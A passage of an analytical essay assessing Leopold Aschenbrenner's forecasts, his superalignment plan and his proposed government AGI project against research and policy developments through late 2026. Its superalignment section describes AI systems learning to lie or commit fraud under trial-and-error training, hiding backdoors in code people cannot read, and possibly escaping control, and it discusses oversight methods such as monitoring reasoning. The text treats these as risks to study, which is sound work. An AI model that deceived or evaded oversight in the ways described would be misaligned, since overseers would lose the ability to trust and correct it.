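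METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some separate evidence from a small experiment. Researchers randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times on that one task.

### Better experiments from the same chips

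Aschenbrenner responded to the compute bottleneck objection by arguing that AI would use experiment compute at least ten times as well as people do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came close to testing this in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. Each model decided which experiments to run, and the same separate coding agent always ran them, using a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the models were measured against the best human attempt on each problem.

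Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025. At that pace, it would reach ten times that of the best human attempts in a little over six months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's earlier model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

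Other results suggest a slower path. The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Every problem came with a clear score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Aschenbrenner also expected AI to develop superhuman intuition about how experiments will turn out. On the current trend, models would not get close to the limit of what anyone can predict until around 2030.

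Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 submitted solutions and about 1,600 other experiments. They found combinations and modifications of published methods but no new invention. The human experts produced none either, so the problems may not have required any.

Choosing what to study is a different skill, and models are further behind at it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions to the researchers but matched their concrete approaches much less closely. This measures agreement with human researchers, though, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against the model.

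### Controlling systems smarter than people

A fast takeoff would leave little time to learn how to control the resulting AI. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains why the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would stop working. People rate a model's outputs and training strengthens the behavior they prefer, so the method requires people who can tell good outputs from bad. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a language of its own invention, no one could tell whether the code contained a security backdoor.

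Training by trial and error could teach an AI bad habits. If a lab trains an AI this way to run a business and make money, the AI may learn to lie or commit fraud, because those strategies sometimes work. The lab would want to add limits such as "don't break the law", but it can't penalize violations that nobody notices.

Aschenbrenner plans to start with systems only somewhat smarter than people, where he thinks a mix of imperfect methods will mostly work. Judging work is usually easier than producing it, and an AI assistant can point a human reviewer to a suspicious line of code. Honesty that a model learns on easy questions may carry over to questions too hard for people to check. At OpenAI, he helped study a version of this in which a small model supervised a larger one, and the method closed part of the gap between them. Researchers could also read a model's written reasoning and look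 inside the model for signs of lying.

Once people trust these systems, millions of copies would work on aligning their much smarter successors. Aschenbrenner wants labs to be ready to give this research a large share of their compute. He expects failures, so he also wants backup defenses, including isolated clusters, constant monitoring and models trained without dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry.

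Aschenbrenner is optimistic because models often generalize as their developers intended, and because he expected the first AGIs to reason in readable, plain English. Yet he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan." In less than a year, labs could go from systems whose mistakes are embarrassing to ones whose mistakes are catastrophic. By then the systems would probably no longer reason in words, and he counted only a few dozen serious researchers working on the problem.

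Evidence since then supports Aschenbrenner's fears more than his hopes. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so before the first AGIs arrive, labs may lose the readable reasoning he was counting on. The agent incidents of 2026, some of which AI Forecast Ledger lists, suggest that labs can't yet reliably enforce even simple limits on what their systems do.

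Aschenbrenner himself worried that automated alignment research might fall behind automated capabilities research because it has fewer trustworthy measures of success. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some evidence for this in *TASTE*, where they asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Experienced researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time, while Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An AI that can raise benchmark scores but is a poor judge of safety research would speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

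### Critics on both sides

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, replied to the essays in 2024. He agreed that superintelligence could come soon and that the labs were not serious enough about the risks, but he thought Aschenbrenner was badly wrong about how solvable alignment is. In his view, controllable superintelligence is far more speculative than superintelligence itself, and a country that races to build it is likely to destroy itself and everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also took the forecasts seriously in 2024 but considered the alignment plan inadequate.

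Asking AI systems to solve alignment is circular, because people have to trust the systems before relying on their research, and they need the research to know whether to trust the systems. Aschenbrenner proposes scaling up gradually, with very high confidence in the methods before each further order of magnitude. But he also expects labs to do only one or a few big training runs during the intelligence explosion, each several orders of magnitude beyond the one before. A lab that does this skips the intermediate systems on which it was supposed to check its methods. The plan is much more plausible if takeoff is slow, which he considers less likely.

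Other critics think he exaggerates the danger. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI should be easier to control than people, because developers can inspect every part of a model and training shapes it directly. This is fair for current models, but developers still need to recognize bad behavior before they can train it away. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in 2025 that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt, and that ordinary safeguards such as audits and limited access can contain systems nobody has perfectly aligned. Their case depends heavily on slow change, so a rapid takeoff inside a lab would weaken it.

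Whether anyone will slow down is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to be improving itself within a few years and says nobody is prepared. Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling if necessary but can't solve the problem alone. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Aschenbrenner has argued against a pause and would rather use part of a lead over China to work on safety.

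## The case for The Project: China, espionage and who should be in command

A lead over China can give the United States time to work on safety only if the country keeps that lead. Aschenbrenner thinks the labs are throwing their lead away and that only the government can protect it. He sets out his remedy in *The Project*.

### What he proposes

Aschenbrenner's main version of The Project is a joint venture between the AI labs, the large cloud companies and the government, perhaps under defense contracts. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He writes that outright nationalization is possible, but he expects something smoother. The labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The merger would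 go well beyond the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed, which are separate companies that compete for contracts.

Congress as a whole knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid repeating that and suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials. The government would keep the military uses of superintelligence, but companies could sell civilian products once the dangerous period had passed. Boeing did something similar when it used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

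He also wants two groups of foreign partners. Close allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would help build superintelligence. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance wouldn't use superintelligence to attack them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. The Quebec precedent is not very reassuring for allies, because in 1946 Congress, which didn't know about the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American atomic secrets.

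Aschenbrenner predicts that a US government AGI project will happen between late 2026 and 2028. His argument that it *should* happen depends on premises about war, China, security, command and safety.

### The lesson of the Gulf War

The China essay in *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what better technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

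Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A one-year lead would then equal more than ten years of progress at the usual pace, and a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks such a lead would be enough to disarm even a nuclear power, using sensors to find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles before launch.

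The same arithmetic weakens his stronger claim that a lead of months could be decisive. A two-month lead would amount to a technological lead of about two years, which seldom decides a war. For a lead of months to be decisive, the first superintelligence would have to win almost immediately, perhaps by hacking, before anyone could manufacture new weapons. He presents such a quick victory only as a possibility.

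The Gulf War is also a less clear-cut example than he suggests. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology was so devastating because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. And Iraq had no nuclear weapons. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to find nearly all of its weapons, because one surviving submarine can destroy many cities.

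A rival might also attack before losing the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one great power sought permanent dominance, others would sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks and, if that failed, might bomb its data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and warn that an American Manhattan Project would provoke such attacks.

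Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He writes that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous", and he proposes guarding the data centers and offering China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. But when China learns it can't win, it also has its last good chance to attack, so the United States would be making the offer when its lead was most dangerous.

Deterrence by sabotage has problems too. China would need to know how close an American lab was to superintelligence, which the lab itself might not know, and threats to bomb a nuclear-armed country are hard to believe. Hendrycks and his coauthors may well be too optimistic about how stable their standoff would be. But that isn't an argument for Aschenbrenner's plan, because an unstable standoff makes an open race more dangerous.

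### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner thought China could outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms, although many people in the field at the time thought US export controls on chips had left it unable to compete. He expected power to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has.

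Aschenbrenner argues that China's worse chip factories would hardly matter, because manufacturing chips is a small part of the cost of a data center. By his figures, chips are 50% to 60% of that cost, and making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of its price. Manufacturing is therefore at most about 12% of the total, so if it cost China three times as much, the data center would cost less than a quarter more.

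This is a good argument about cost, but China has struggled to make enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Aschenbrenner projected that a single American cluster would have the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. He had also been surprised that China could still buy the advanced memory these chips need, and the United States restricted those sales in December 2024.

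Chinese labs stayed within months of the American leaders anyway. Aschenbrenner was right that China could compete, but he wrongly expected the size of the largest cluster to mostly determine who was ahead.

It is harder to say whether theft explains it. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and no public evidence shows a leak on that scale, though a successful theft could stay secret for years. The breakthroughs he had in mind were the training methods that would get models past the data shortage. DeepSeek released R1 only months after OpenAI's o1, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. If Chinese researchers can rediscover such methods that fast, even perfect security would protect a lead of only a few months.

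### Guarding the weights

The security essay in *Situational Awareness* discusses the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Aschenbrenner's worst fear is that China steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and starts its own. He thinks the algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, whereas export controls raised its computing costs perhaps threefold. A spy could pass on many of these secrets in an hour's conversation. Thousands of people at the labs had access to them, although he guesses that only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

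Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Stopping North Korea would take level 3, and having a chance against the most capable states would take level 4. RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, reached a similar view in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It identified 38 ways to steal a model and defined five levels of security. The highest level should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND thought labs would need help from the national security community to reach it.

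The public cases since then have been less dramatic than a theft of weights. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he worked with Chinese companies. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which the labs could use to train their own models. Moving researchers to a bunker would not stop this kind of collection as long as a lab sells access to its models.

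Aschenbrenner wants data centers with no outside network connections, guarded like military bases. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in sealed rooms built for classified material, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. One security expert told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the model weights if that were its top priority. The expert said that reducing the chance of theft below 10% would take more or less a government project. Labs also have a commercial reason to limit security, because a company that accepts a 10% slowdown for it may lose to one that doesn't.

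Governments also lose secrets to spies. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He praises the physicists who imposed secrecy on atomic research "just in time", but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed the Manhattan Project's bomb design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it.

Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that only a government can vet employees thoroughly, imprison people who leak secrets and protect a site from commandos. But I don't see how a merger follows from that.

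Aschenbrenner says security alone makes a government project necessary, but his evidence supports government protection of several labs just as well as a single project. Boeing and Lockheed compete to build secret aircraft under the government's security rules, and AI labs could work the same way.

### One chain of command

Aschenbrenner's argument against private command of superintelligence applies even if labs are secure against spies. The chief executive of a lab that built superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the employees' cooperation, because AI would be doing their jobs. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He writes that the US military could already seize power, but that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. No lab has institutions with a comparable record.

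But those restraints depend on people. A president who wants to misuse the army needs thousands of soldiers to obey. Aschenbrenner argues elsewhere that superintelligence would change this, because a dictator with robotic soldiers and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient" would no longer have to fear coups or popular revolts. He is writing about China, but the same reasoning applies to any government. A single American project would give one government the same capability and leave no rival lab able to resist.

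Forethought's *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) argues tentatively against merging the labs, largely because a merger would concentrate power. Separate projects can check one another and give outsiders more than one supplier. The other effects are less clear, since a merger would reduce racing among Western companies but might intensify the race with China, and it could make security better or worse.

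People on the political right object too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government and could leave the United States with a Chinese-style social credit system, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central control.

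Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation and thinks allies would be a further check. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like. He makes a convincing case against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but his plan still lacks most of the safeguards that would make a single state project better.

### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could decide whether superintelligence is safe. A two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, while a two-month lead would force it to race. He considers a treaty fanciful, because either side could break it with a secret crash program and win. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of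 warheads, so neither gained much by cheating.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that Aschenbrenner's premises undermine his conclusion. If superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, it is also powerful enough to provoke a war between great powers, escape its makers' control or destroy democracy in the country that wins. A government that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race. They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side races only because it fears the other will.

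In a simple example, whether a government should hold back depends on how much it trusts the other to do the same. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a two-sided race at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half.

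Aschenbrenner would say that *p* is nowhere near one half, because nobody can verify restraint. His own forecasts weaken that reply, because they include clusters that use 10 GW of power, which a country can't easily hide. But better algorithms would let a country cheat with a smaller cluster each year, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

An American crash program could also prompt China to start a rival one. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes China's current approach as "state steering," in which Beijing directs private labs through regulation, procurement and access to computing power, and says Beijing worries that taking them over would drive away talent. If China did start its own version of The Project, the United States might have to move so fast that it could not use any of its lead to work on safety.

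### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

Aschenbrenner bases his confidence that the government will act on two precedents. In early March 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government was slower to act on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, a government committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for research, and the full effort began only in December 1941, after scientists agreed that a bomb was possible. He expects a similar consensus about AGI.

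Both precedents show that Washington can move suddenly, but not that it will choose this response. Electricity, steel, computing and jet engines all became essential to military power, and the government mostly bought them from private industry. It kept the last steps of making a weapon secret and left the rest of the supply chain open. If AI is also a general input that becomes a weapon only when combined with secret data and equipment, the Pentagon can protect that data and equipment without taking over the labs.

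The best reply is that someone who steals weights, unlike someone who steals electricity, gets a reusable copy of the most expensive part of an AI system. A model that can work by itself also needs few additions to be useful. Aschenbrenner's comparison therefore becomes stronger as models become more capable, but it still supports tight security more directly than it supports a merger.

Another difference is that atomic bombs had no commercial market in 1942, whereas the AI industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding, according to an estimate in *Soft Nationalization*. That essay calls a government consolidation of frontier AI "legally, politically, and practically unlikely" and predicts that officials will increase their control gradually, through many smaller measures. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) also argues that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

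The Manhattan Project is also a warning about races. The United States built the bomb because it feared Germany would get it first, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere close. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else kept working on it.

"Inevitable" is too strong, then, unless the prediction is very loose. Aschenbrenner often adds "in some form" or "one way or another", which, read loosely, would cover any close relationship between labs and the Pentagon. His specific claims are easier to check. He predicts that the labs will merge, the core researchers will move to a secure site, Congress will pay, and the national security state will be in charge.

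### What Washington has done

The idea came closest to official endorsement in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. Congress has not created such a program.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, borrowed the comparison but has a different purpose. It joins 15 federal agencies with companies and national laboratories to use AI for science, according to the government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025) reported 24 participating companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies remain separate competitors. The largest machine planned for the Energy Department's laboratories would have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according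 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (2025). xAI had a cluster with that many chips in 2024, so the government isn't building frontier AI itself.

Officials have gone further in getting early access to models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department evaluate new models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary process that gives the government access for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The White House decided to withhold its evaluation framework from the public, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

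Arrangements described as "voluntary" may already be less voluntary than they seem. The Cairo Review describes how the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over a suspected way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem didn't justify broad restrictions, so officials were deciding whether the public could use a model its developer considered ready. The article calls this kind of control "soft nationalization" and predicts that a full takeover would come only after a crisis.

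The Pentagon and Anthropic fought openly over who should control the military's use of Claude. Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to change the company's terms using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

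In September a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Aschenbrenner correctly foresaw that officials would refuse to let a company decide how the military uses AI. But the designation pushes a leading lab away from defense work, while The Project would need to bring that lab in.

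Trump also said in June that the government might take stakes in the leading labs, days after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Lichtenberg. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a share of their businesses* that Sam Altman had floated a stake of 5%. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake by July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). These proposals are mainly about sharing profits, and a 5% stake would not put the government in command of a lab.

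The government's new vocabulary can make its plans sound closer to Aschenbrenner's than they are. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an order of September 29 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the new term also covers ordinary AI. The same day, the administration announced a voluntary industry accord, and the vice president praised working with companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". An intelligence chief at the top fits Aschenbrenner's picture, but the task force has no lab to run. It coordinates policy and consults the public, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

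By early December 2026 the government had not taken over any leading lab or merged one with a rival. xAI combined with SpaceX that year, but that was a commercial deal between two of Musk's companies. Spencer Ackerman was still calling for a takeover on October 30, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). But Aschenbrenner's window has only just opened and runs to the end of 2028.

Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal only after the United States was clearly winning the AI race, but the two governments have started talking while the race is still close. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans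 must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. None of this is a treaty that either side could verify.
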